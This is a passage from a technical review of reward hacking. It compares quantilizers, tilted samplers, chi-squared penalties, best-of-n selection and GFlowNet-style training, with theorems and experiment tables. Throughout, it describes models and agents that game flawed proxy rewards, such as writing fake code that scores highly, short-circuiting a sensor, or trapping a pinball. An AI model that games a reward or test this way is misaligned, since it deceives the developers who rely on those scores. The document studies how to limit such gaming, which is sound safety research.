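If the reward has no upper limit, neither does this ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most e^β and the denominator is at least 1, so the ratio is at most e^β. That is 7.4 at β = 2, 148 at β = 5 and 3.3 million at β = 15. The ratio can come very close to this limit. If one answer in a billion has a reward of 1 and all the rest have 0, the sampler at β = 15 gives the rare answer about 3.3 million times as often as the base model does. The guarantee therefore carries over in a useful form only when β is small. A sampler matches the guarantee of a 0.1-quantilizer for all rewards in this range only if β is at most log 10, or about 2.3.

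Replacing rewards with ranks lowers the cap on how much the sampler can multiply an answer's probability. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an answer's quantile as its reward, meaning the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. Without ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of exp(β × quantile) is (e^β − 1)/β. The largest density ratio is then β/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 15.0 at β = 15 instead of 3.3 million, and ties can only lower it. The sampler becomes a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff. At β = 100, only the top 5% of answers gain probability, and at β = 1,000 only the top 1% do. Ranking ignores how far one answer outscores another, so an answer that the proxy overrates by a thousand points gains no more than one that barely comes first.

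With a pass/fail reward, the tilted sampler approaches an exact quantilizer as β grows, with q equal to the base model's pass rate. If the base model passes 20% of the time, the sampler's expected hidden harm can be at most five times the base model's.

A sampler that multiplies the base model's probability by a positive reward R has a density ratio of R(y) divided by the base model's average reward. In the sorting example, this is at most 4/2.13, or about 1.9. But the ratio has no general cap when the sampler's target leaves out the base model. The literal sampler in that example writes the fake 40% of the time, 40 times as often as the base model. If the base model wrote the fake once in a million attempts, the sampler would still write it 40% of the time, and the ratio would be 400,000.

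The cap also rules out the models that Kwa and colleagues used to show how a KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, a model with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 gave certain extreme answers about ten trillion times as often as the base model, which is far more than the cap allows for any practical choice of q.

### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee is weak when the base distribution often produces unsafe outputs. If a base model writes insecure code in 5% of its answers, a 0.1-quantilizer might do so in 50%, and a 0.05-quantilizer might do so every time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. A uniform distribution over all options is a particularly poor choice because it carries no information about what is safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision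 rules, including quantilizers with a uniform base. Using a better base distribution and a larger q would strengthen the guarantee, but this approach assumes that a fairly safe model already exists.

A quantilizer can do badly even when the proxy's errors cancel out under the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to proxies that may underrate answers as well as overrate them. Suppose a proxy underrates 90% of answers by 1 and overrates the top-scoring 10% by 9. Its average error under the base model is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks only answers that are overrated by 9. If the proxy can underrate answers without limit and we know only its average error, imitating the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. We can recover a bound for other strategies by counting only the overstatements,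 which in this example average 0.9 over all answers. Dividing by 0.1 correctly gives a possible loss of 9. This bound requires knowing how often and how badly the proxy overrates answers, even if its errors average to zero.

The caps also multiply when a model makes many choices. A model that chooses each of 20 steps from the better half of its options can double the probability of each step, which can make a particular sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If the steps are independent and their harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most twice the base total. But some harms come from a combination of steps that are harmless separately. Ranking complete sequences instead of single steps solves this, because a cap of 1/q then applies to the whole sequence. This is easy for a chatbot's answers, which a developer can generate in bulk and discard, but harder for an agent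 acting in the world, because nobody can run a real task 1,000 times and keep one of the best 100 outcomes.

The last objection is that the cap limits performance, because it applies to good answers as well as bad ones. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most 1% of the time. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects quantilization not to be cost-effective. The performance loss depends on how the rewards are distributed. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the top 10% of answers average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01% average 3.96. Sampling from the top 0.01% instead of the top 10% therefore slightly more than doubles the gain in proxy reward but multiplies the possible hidden harm by 1,000. That is a poor trade when the base model already does the task fairly well.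 But developers often use reward training to teach a model things it can hardly do, and on those tasks a quantilizer loses most of the benefit.

### Tests with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses agents that move between states, some of which report a false reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there.

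They proved that this agent does well if false rewards are rare and good states are common. Suppose a fraction f of states are corrupt, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, for every δ. If the threshold is 1 − √f, at least a fraction √f of all states pass it, so at most f/√f = √f of the passing states are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this average is at most about 0.06 lower than that of an agent that knows the true rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents can lose nearly all the reward under the same conditions.

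Everitt and colleagues also show that some kinds of randomness don't help. In their example, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A soft-max agent, which samples actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value, ends up in the corrupt state almost every time because so many actions lead there. The quantilizer samples states rather than actions, so it picks the honest one half the time. A quantilizer that sampled actions uniformly would do just as badly as the soft-max agent. The advantage comes from a base distribution that gives the corrupt state little weight, however many actions lead to it.

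An experiment tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four honest tiles worth 0.9, and all other tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and δ is the quantilizer's threshold.

| | 1 honest tile | 2 honest tiles | 4 honest tiles |
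|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With two or four honest tiles, the quantilizer got roughly what a random choice among the high-reward tiles would give (0.60 and 0.72). With one honest tile, a random choice would give 0.45, but the quantilizer with the highest threshold got only 0.05, barely more than soft-max. Its average reported reward was 0.98, so it must have spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The results varied widely between runs, because an agent that commits to one tile spends the whole run on either an honest tile or the corrupt one.

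Carey tried quantilization on three harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. In the first, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, and the agent kept the car on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot has to keep moving without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, and the robot leaned over and fell. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the agent did.

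The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents in every task. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Taylor's guarantee applied only in the pinball task, because the proxy reward there could be higher than the true reward but never lower.

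Carey points out that the networks only approximate the quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of the base distribution. The top 1% is about four of the 380 pinball games and 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations. A network trained on four games will often make moves that no demonstrator would, so the cap on the density ratio no longer holds. The same applies to a GFlowNet that has not reached its target distribution.

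### Limiting density ratios with a penalty

A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between a hard cap and a KL penalty because it depends on the density ratio itself, whereas the KL penalty depends on its logarithm. If an answer becomes a million times as likely, it adds about 14 times its new probability to the KL divergence and about a million times its new probability to the chi-squared divergence.

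Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the chi-squared divergence. They define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the base model, after optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour. If that correlation is ρ, and σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base model, they prove that

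(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ]

The square root is the most a model can gain from the part of the proxy that does not track true reward. A perfect proxy has ρ = 1, so the penalty disappears. In the sorting example, ρ is 0.85. For the tilted sampler at β = 1, the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 2.33, which is above the base model's 2.09 and close to the actual 2.41. The KL theorem guaranteed only 1.95. At β = 4, the formula guarantees at least 1.00, and the actual reward is 1.07.

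Developers have to know ρ to use this guarantee, and ρ is hard to measure when errors are rare. A sample of 100 answers from the base model has a 37% chance of containing no fakes. The proxy and the true reward would match perfectly in that sample, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold measure. The base model had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With a KL penalty of the best strength, the median of five runs was 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty it was 16.94. Using either penalty made far more difference than the choice between them. The 0.13 gap between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty gives better answers.

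Another of their experiments, a simulation of diabetes treatment, bears on the problem of repeated choices. The policy gave insulin at each step, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money. Small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels, so a penalty on changes to single actions does not prevent the harm. The best policy with a KL penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands). When the penalty also covered the states the policy reached, the result was −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. Almost all the improvement came from adding states to the penalty, and little came from replacing KL with chi-squared.

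Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. They assume that the proxy has a mean squared error of ε² on the base model's answers. The proxy's average error on any model's answers is then at most ε times the square root of that model's average density ratio. For best-of-n, this bound is at most ε·√n, which for ε = 0.03 grows from 0.09 at n = 10 to 0.95 at n = 1,000. They prove that in some cases best-of-n loses about this much, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of n, its loss can shrink only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε.

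They propose a method that achieves this better rate, called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the distribution that is optimal under a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence divided by β:

π(y) = π₀(y) · max( 0, β·(r(y) − λ) )

The method draws a batch of answers from the base model and finds the λ that makes the density ratios average 1. It then draws more answers, accepts each with probability proportional to its ratio, and returns the first accepted. In a test using a flawed reward model on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, but the new method's accuracy did not.

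As under any chi-squared penalty, the density ratio rises linearly with reward, but answers that score below λ get no probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio never exceeds β + 1. In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand is bad and the proxy overrates it by 1, at β = 15 the exponential sampler gives the bad answer 99.97% of the time and the linear sampler gives it 1.6% of the time. A GFlowNet could be trained on either target. But if the rare answer were the only good one, the linear sampler would still give it only 1.6% of the time.

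## What happens when samplers and maximizers choose answers with the same flawed reward?

Developers can use a reward without training a model on it. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a selection rule such as best-of-n decides which answer the user sees. Researchers can replace best-of-n with a sampling rule and keep the language model and reward the same, so incomplete training cannot explain any difference in the results. In several of these comparisons, true quality fell as best-of-n considered more answers but held steady or improved under the sampler. However, the sampler usually also optimized the reward less strongly.

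### A sampler that revises its answers

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduced a sampler called QAlign. It aims at the tilted distribution, which is hard to sample from directly because Z is a sum over all possible answers. QAlign avoids calculating Z by revising one answer many times, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. The base model writes an answer.
2. QAlign picks a random position in the answer, keeps the text before it, and has the base model write a new ending.
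3. The reward model scores the revised answer, and QAlign accepts it with probability min(1, exp(β·(r_new − r_old)) · L_old/L_new), where L is the length in tokens. If it rejects the revision, it records the old answer again.
4. QAlign repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the whole list.

(Faria and Smith use β for the reciprocal.) Z cancels because the rule only compares two answers. The base model's probabilities cancel too, because that model writes the new endings. QAlign can therefore work with a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities.

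Suppose that in the sorting example all answers have the same length and every revision rewrites the whole answer. The base model takes 100 steps on average to write the fake, and at β = 4 QAlign always accepts it. QAlign then rejects nearly every alternative, including 98% of the correct programs, and stays on the fake for an average of 177 steps. It therefore spends 177/277, or 64%, of its steps on the fake, equal to the fake's share of the tilted distribution.

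QAlign turns the list into a single answer by voting. For questions with a definite answer, such as a number, it returns the most common one. For open-ended prompts, it returns the answer whose wording overlaps most with the others.

Faria and Smith tested this on a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from before its preference training. They drew 1,024 answers per question with each method. The weighted vote counts each of the base model's answers in proportion to exp(β·r). The last row uses a version that the model's developers trained with DPO.

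| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted vote | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

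The first two benchmarks test mathematics, the next two test factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. On every benchmark, QAlign beat the other three methods that used the same model. The DPO model with a majority vote did slightly better than QAlign on three of the five, but had a lower average.

Another experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward model trained for that task and up to 4,096 answers per problem. Best-of-n at first improved with more answers and moved ahead of QAlign, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign kept improving. On a variant of the benchmark with changed numbers and added irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and best-of-n and the weighted vote were hurt most. QAlign did about as well as a plain majority vote, which ignores the reward.

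### Lower pressure and a vote

These results show that QAlign can use a flawed reward without getting worse as the number of samples grows. They don't show that sampling is the reason, because QAlign's β stayed fixed while best-of-n optimized the reward more strongly as n grew. Faria and Smith point this out and derive a rough equivalence in which best-of-n resembles a tilted distribution whose β grows with √(2·log n).

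The difference in pressure was probably large. Faria and Smith chose β so that QAlign accepted about half of its revisions. If rewards follow a bell curve and each revision is a completely new answer, that acceptance rate implies an average proxy reward about 0.95 standard deviations above the base model's. On the same assumption about rewards, best-of-4 averages 1.03 standard deviations above it and best-of-1,024 about 3.2. QAlign's actual figure may be higher, since its revisions keep part of the old answer. Even so, the table may compare weak optimization with very strong optimization. A fairer test would compare QAlign with best-of-n at the same average proxy reward.

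The vote is another confound. Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average accuracy is 57% higher than that of a single answer from the base model, so the single answer's accuracy is about 43%. A majority vote without a reward reaches 62.3%, so voting alone could account for about 20 of the 24 points that QAlign gains. They do not report the accuracy of a single random answer from QAlign's list, which would measure the effect of sampling without a vote.

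Voting also removes much of the randomness that defines a sampler. In the sorting example at β = 1, a single draw is correct 56% of the time. If answers of the same kind count as votes for each other, a vote over many draws is correct every time. At β = 4, a single draw picks the fake 64% of the time, and the vote picks it every time. The vote switches to the fake near β = 3.4, where the fake becomes more common than the correct code. Voting is therefore better than a single draw when good answers outnumber each kind of bad answer, and worse otherwise.

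The weighted vote helps to show how much the target distribution matters, because it estimates the same vote as QAlign and the two should agree with enough samples. The weighted vote averaged 59.2%, less than the plain vote, but IFEval accounts for that shortfall. On the other four benchmarks, the weighted vote averaged 61.6%, the plain vote 59.7% and QAlign 65.0%. Faria and Smith suggest that the weighted vote does worse when the base model rarely writes high-reward answers, because a few answers then carry most of the weight. This should be a minor problem if the pressure was as low as estimated above, since 1,024 weighted answers would be equivalent to about 410 direct samples from the target. If the pressure was 2.5 standard deviations instead of 0.95, they would be equivalent to only about two. So either QAlign was under much more pressure than estimated, or something besides the target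 distribution explains its advantage.

Image models provide some evidence that doesn't involve voting. In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) used a sampler to guide a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, their method proposes several versions of the image, estimates the reward each would earn when finished, and keeps the promising ones while accounting for how likely they are under the original model. The reward's influence increases gradually. The sampler earned at least as much target reward as fine-tuned models, kept more variety, and scored better on rewards it had not optimized. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's failures to its tendency to concentrate on a few modes.

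This comparison is better matched than the one with best-of-n, because the sampler's results did not come from a lower proxy reward. But the other rewards are also proxies, and the sampler was compared with fine-tuning methods that may have missed their own target distributions. The comparison also used images, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

### Samplers can peak and fall too

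As in the sorting example, a sampler's true reward can fall if β keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by replacing each proxy reward with its percentile among the base model's answers. Each method can then be described by a single setting, n for best-of-n and β for the tilted distribution, which controls how strongly it favours high percentiles.

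They state a theorem that, as this setting increases, expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem requires that the true reward be bounded and that a higher setting always shift the odds toward answers with higher proxy rewards. Both best-of-n and the tilted distribution meet these conditions. True reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking".

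The theorem is too strong as stated, so a developer who sees true reward begin to fall after a rise can't be sure that the peak has passed. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion does hold for both methods if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, as in the most familiar case, where quality improves up to a point and then declines.

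In one of their examples, true reward is highest for answers at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best answer earns 1, the base model averages 0.19. Best-of-12 raises this to 0.68, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.27. An exact sampler of the tilted distribution overoptimizes almost exactly as best-of-n does, averaging 0.66 at β = 12 and 0.27 at β = 100.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a method called Best-of-Poisson, which gives nearly the same result as sampling from the tilted distribution. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. When rewards are percentiles, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

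The random batch size makes little difference unless n is very small. Best-of-10 returns an answer from the top 1% of the base model's answers 9.6% of the time. A tilted distribution with the same average percentile (β of about 11) does so 10.4% of the time. If the top 1% consists of reward hacks, the two methods return hacks about equally often. They can differ more with raw rewards, because the tilted distribution then depends on how much an answer is overrated as well as on its rank.

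### Choosing β with true rewards

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the base model and samples one of them with probability proportional to exp(β·r). It approaches the tilted distribution as n grows with β fixed, and best-of-n as β grows with n fixed. With a suitable β, it can therefore consider more answers without indefinitely increasing the optimization pressure on the reward.

Khalaf and colleagues choose β with HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. For an exact tilted sampler, a small increase in β raises the expected true reward if the true and proxy rewards are positively correlated among the sampler's own answers, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. At the best β, the correlation is zero. In the sorting example, the best β is about 1.35, which gives an average true reward of 2.44, only slightly higher than at β = 1.

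They first tested their methods with an artificial error. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true rewards. The proxy matched these scores except among the top summaries, where they reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. True quality rose and then fell under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best β beat best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

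A second experiment used proxies that had learned their errors in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger gold model, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, the gold reward peaked and then fell under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, as it had under best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Label noise made this pattern more pronounced. Soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n grew.

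That result follows partly from the tuning. Soft best-of-n becomes the base model when β = 0 and best-of-n when β is very large, so the best β cannot do worse than either on the data used to choose it. A developer could also avoid the fall by using best-of-n and stopping at the best n, which HedgeTune can find too. With the right β, a larger n does less damage to the sampler than to best-of-n, but the sampler did not reach a noticeably higher true reward than best-of-n at its best n.

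In some runs, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, so the gold reward fell from the start and the best choice was β = 0, which makes no use of the proxy. In others, the gold reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. A fixed rule, such as accepting half of all revisions, would not detect either case because the acceptance rate depends only on the proxy.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also compared soft best-of-n with best-of-n, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A small OLMo 2 model wrote the answers, and GPT-4o rated how harmless they were. With a weak reward model, the quality of the chosen answers fell when n was large, but it fell less with soft best-of-n. The paper's mathematical bounds favour best-of-n when the reward model has no errors. When it has errors, they favour soft best-of-n only under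 certain conditions.

### Using the same scores with and without a random draw

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tuned more than β. They raise the base model's probability to a power α, so the target becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp(β·r(y))

With α = 1, this is the ordinary tilted distribution. A larger α more strongly favors answers that are already likely under the base model. The method, called SLOP for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", extends to several models, each with its own weight. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using 200 questions with known answers.

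They first tested it on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answer and 66.1% when it gave its most likely one. They paired it with an artificial proxy that favoured the right option at a rate they could set. Since each question has at most five options, they could calculate the target distribution exactly. They evaluated on 4,041 questions not used for tuning.

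A maximizer that follows only the proxy is as accurate as the proxy, so it does very badly when the proxy is usually wrong. The tuned sampler generally did at least as well as either the base model or the proxy alone. When the proxy was reliable, the tuning gave the base model almost no weight. With α fixed at 1 and no negative weights allowed, β fell to zero when the proxy's accuracy was 40% or less, about the rate of random guessing. When Wang and colleagues allowed negative weights, β became negative for such proxies, because an option that a very bad proxy scores highly is probably wrong.

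This is good evidence that the right β depends on how reliable the proxy is. Suppose a proxy gives one point to one of four options and is correct 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, its choice multiplies the odds of the favoured option relative to any other by 0.8/(0.2/3) = 12, which corresponds to β = 2.5. If the proxy is correct 40% of the time, the factor is 2 and β is 0.7. A sampler that uses β = 2.5 for the second proxy gives its choice far too much weight. These values reflect the strength of the proxy's evidence, but a different β can maximize accuracy.

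Their other experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the random draw. Four small language models scored answers to GSM8K problems by the likelihood each model assigned to them, and one of the four also generated the candidate answers. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights of a combined score on 200 problems, then compared two ways of using it on the other 1,119. One sampled a candidate with probability set by its score, and the other always chose the highest-scoring candidate. The table gives the average accuracy for batches of 20 to 200 candidates. Its last column shows the best result from best-of-n using either one model's score or an unweighted sum.

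| Accuracy (%), by model writing the answers | Single answer | Tuned score, sampled | Tuned score, highest | Best untuned best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Choosing the highest score beat sampling in all four rows, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. In every row except the last, the gap is larger than the standard deviation reported for either method. Wang and colleagues had tuned the weights to maximize the sampler's accuracy, which should have favoured it. They illustrate why the maximizer generally does better with a question that has two possible answers. If the score usually ranks the right answer higher, always choosing the higher-scored answer gives the best accuracy, whereas a sampler sometimes picks the other one. The sampler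 reaches the same accuracy only as its weights grow without limit and it turns into a maximizer.

The result might be different for a reward with severe errors at the top of its range. A random draw has some chance of avoiding the overrated answer, as in the sorting example at β = 4, where the sampler still writes correct code 35% of the time. The GSM8K scores, which came from language models, were mostly useful guides to correctness, and the weights corrected some of their faults. None of these studies compared a single random draw with best-of-n using the same badly flawed score and matching the average proxy reward.

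For language models, these experiments support limiting and tuning optimization pressure more than they support sampling itself. QAlign beat best-of-n while β stayed fixed, soft best-of-n maintained its peak performance after tuning, and Wang's team got better answers by keeping a tuned score but removing the random draw.

Choosing β well requires knowing the true reward of many answers, which a flawed reward cannot supply. With 200 tuning problems and up to 200 candidates for each, Wang and colleagues needed the true reward of as many as 40,000 answers. In arithmetic, a program can easily compare each result with a known solution. Medical notes or long research reports would take far more work, because an expert has to read every answer. A smaller sample takes less work but may miss the rare, overrated answers that make a high β dangerous.

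## Have language models trained as samplers been tested for overoptimization?

Hu and colleagues' claim is about training, but the selection experiments leave the language model unchanged. A direct test would train one copy of a model with a GFlowNet loss and another with a reward-maximizing loss, give both the same flawed proxy reward, and track a separate true reward as each copy moves away from the base model. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one could be easy to miss. An experiment on summaries comes fairly close. Better-known results on mathematics and programming show that GFlowNet-style training can produce accurate models, but they don't measure reward hacking.

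### Summaries scored by a separate judge

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. In their system, TBA, some processors keep generating summaries and adding them to a shared replay buffer, while another uses trajectory balance to train the model on batches from the buffer. TBA estimates Z for each post from a batch of 20 summaries instead of learning it.

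The training reward, or proxy reward, came from a model trained on human preferences. A separate "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters was used to evaluate the summaries, so a summary could get a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Bartoldson and colleagues measured distance from the base model using perplexity, which rises as the summaries become less probable under the base model. The table gives their results for a model with 410 million parameters.

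| | Win rate according to the judge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 85% | 1.13 |
| PPO | 86% | 1.14 |
| RLOO | 82% | 1.13 |
| TBA | 86% | 1.13 |

Online DPO gathers new comparisons as it trains. RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. The figures for all three rival methods come from *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

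Bartoldson and colleagues describe TBA as better than all three, but it only ties with PPO on win rate. Its lead over RLOO may not mean much either, because TBA is sensitive to its settings. When they used the newest summaries for 40% of prompts instead of 50%, its win rate fell from 82% to 67%. A near tie would also be expected in theory, because TBA and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both aim at a tilted distribution.

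The experiment has a separate judge and a measure of distance, but it doesn't show how a sampler overoptimizes. Runs lasted between 256 and 825 training steps, and the longer ones tended to have higher win rates. The models had apparently not reached the point where true reward starts to fall, so we can't tell whether a sampler reaches it later than a maximizer, or whether its true reward then falls more slowly. The results also omit the proxy reward. Bartoldson and colleagues plot win rate against perplexity for both TBA and online DPO, but the points for TBA differ mainly in the length of training, while those for online DPO differ in how out of date the training data was.

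Perplexity is a poor substitute for KL divergence in this comparison. The average negative log-probability of a model's answers under the base model equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of those answers. If two models have the same perplexity and write answers of similar length, the one with more varied answers is closer to the base model. Since samplers are supposed to give more varied answers than maximizers, matching the two on perplexity would overstate the samplers' distance from the base model.

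Bartoldson and colleagues raised β from 1 to 20 while training on summaries. On grade-school math problems they raised it to 250, and higher values tended to help until training became unstable at about 330. A very sharp target does little harm on these problems because the reward is based on comparing the final answer with a known solution, so a wrong answer seldom gets a high reward.

### FlowRL and GFlowRL

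Two larger projects also use checkable answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to models that reason at length before answering. For an answer of L tokens, their loss is

w · [ log Z + (1/L)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − β·r̂(y) ]²

The weight w corrects for answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. A small neural network learns to predict log Z from the prompt. The standardized reward r̂ is the answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of eight answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those eight rewards. Dividing by L stops long answers from producing very large updates. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15.

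*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the network that predicts log Z and instead estimates log Z from a group of answers to the same prompt. It also limits the mismatch that any one answer can contribute to an update. The default β is 8.

The table compares both methods with three reward-maximizing reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++. The mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming.

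| | Mathematics, 7B model (%) | Mathematics, 32B model (%) | LiveCodeBench, 7B model (%) | Codeforces rating, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 1208 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1403 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1549 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 1646 |

GFlowRL also trained stably on a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge. It scored only about one point higher than GRPO (83.4% against 82.4%), though it had trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

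These gains in accuracy don't show that the samplers hack less. In mathematics, the training reward and the test both check only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets full credit on both. The programming results are slightly more informative, because code written to pass specific training tests would fail on new problems. Widespread cheating of that kind would probably have lowered FlowRL's scores. But a higher score could equally come from better programming, and neither paper's main results distinguish that from less cheating.

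Both papers show that the samplers' solutions are more varied. GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of FlowRL's solutions at 2.28 out of 5, compared with 1.31 for PPO, and Zhu and colleagues found that human raters ranked the four methods in the same order. But variety helps against a flawed reward only if the additional answers are better than the ones they replace.

The comparisons with maximizers are also less controlled than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues probably reused the scores for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL from Zhu and colleagues, since the two sets are almost exactly the same. Liu and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt for GFlowRL, while Zhu and colleagues drew eight for GRPO and FlowRL, so part of GFlowRL's lead may come from more data. It is unclear whether GRPO had a KL penalty, because Zhu and colleagues report using the standard recipe of a training library, whereas Liu and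 colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero. If there was no penalty, the results compare a sampler with an unrestrained maximizer that stopped early.

### Replacing the normalizer with noise

Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7B model's average accuracy in mathematics was 36.2% with the random number and 35.6% with the learned value. The mathematics behind FlowRL explains most of this result, which looks surprising because the method depends on matching a normalized distribution.

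Leave out the division by length for a moment. The gradient of the loss for one answer is then

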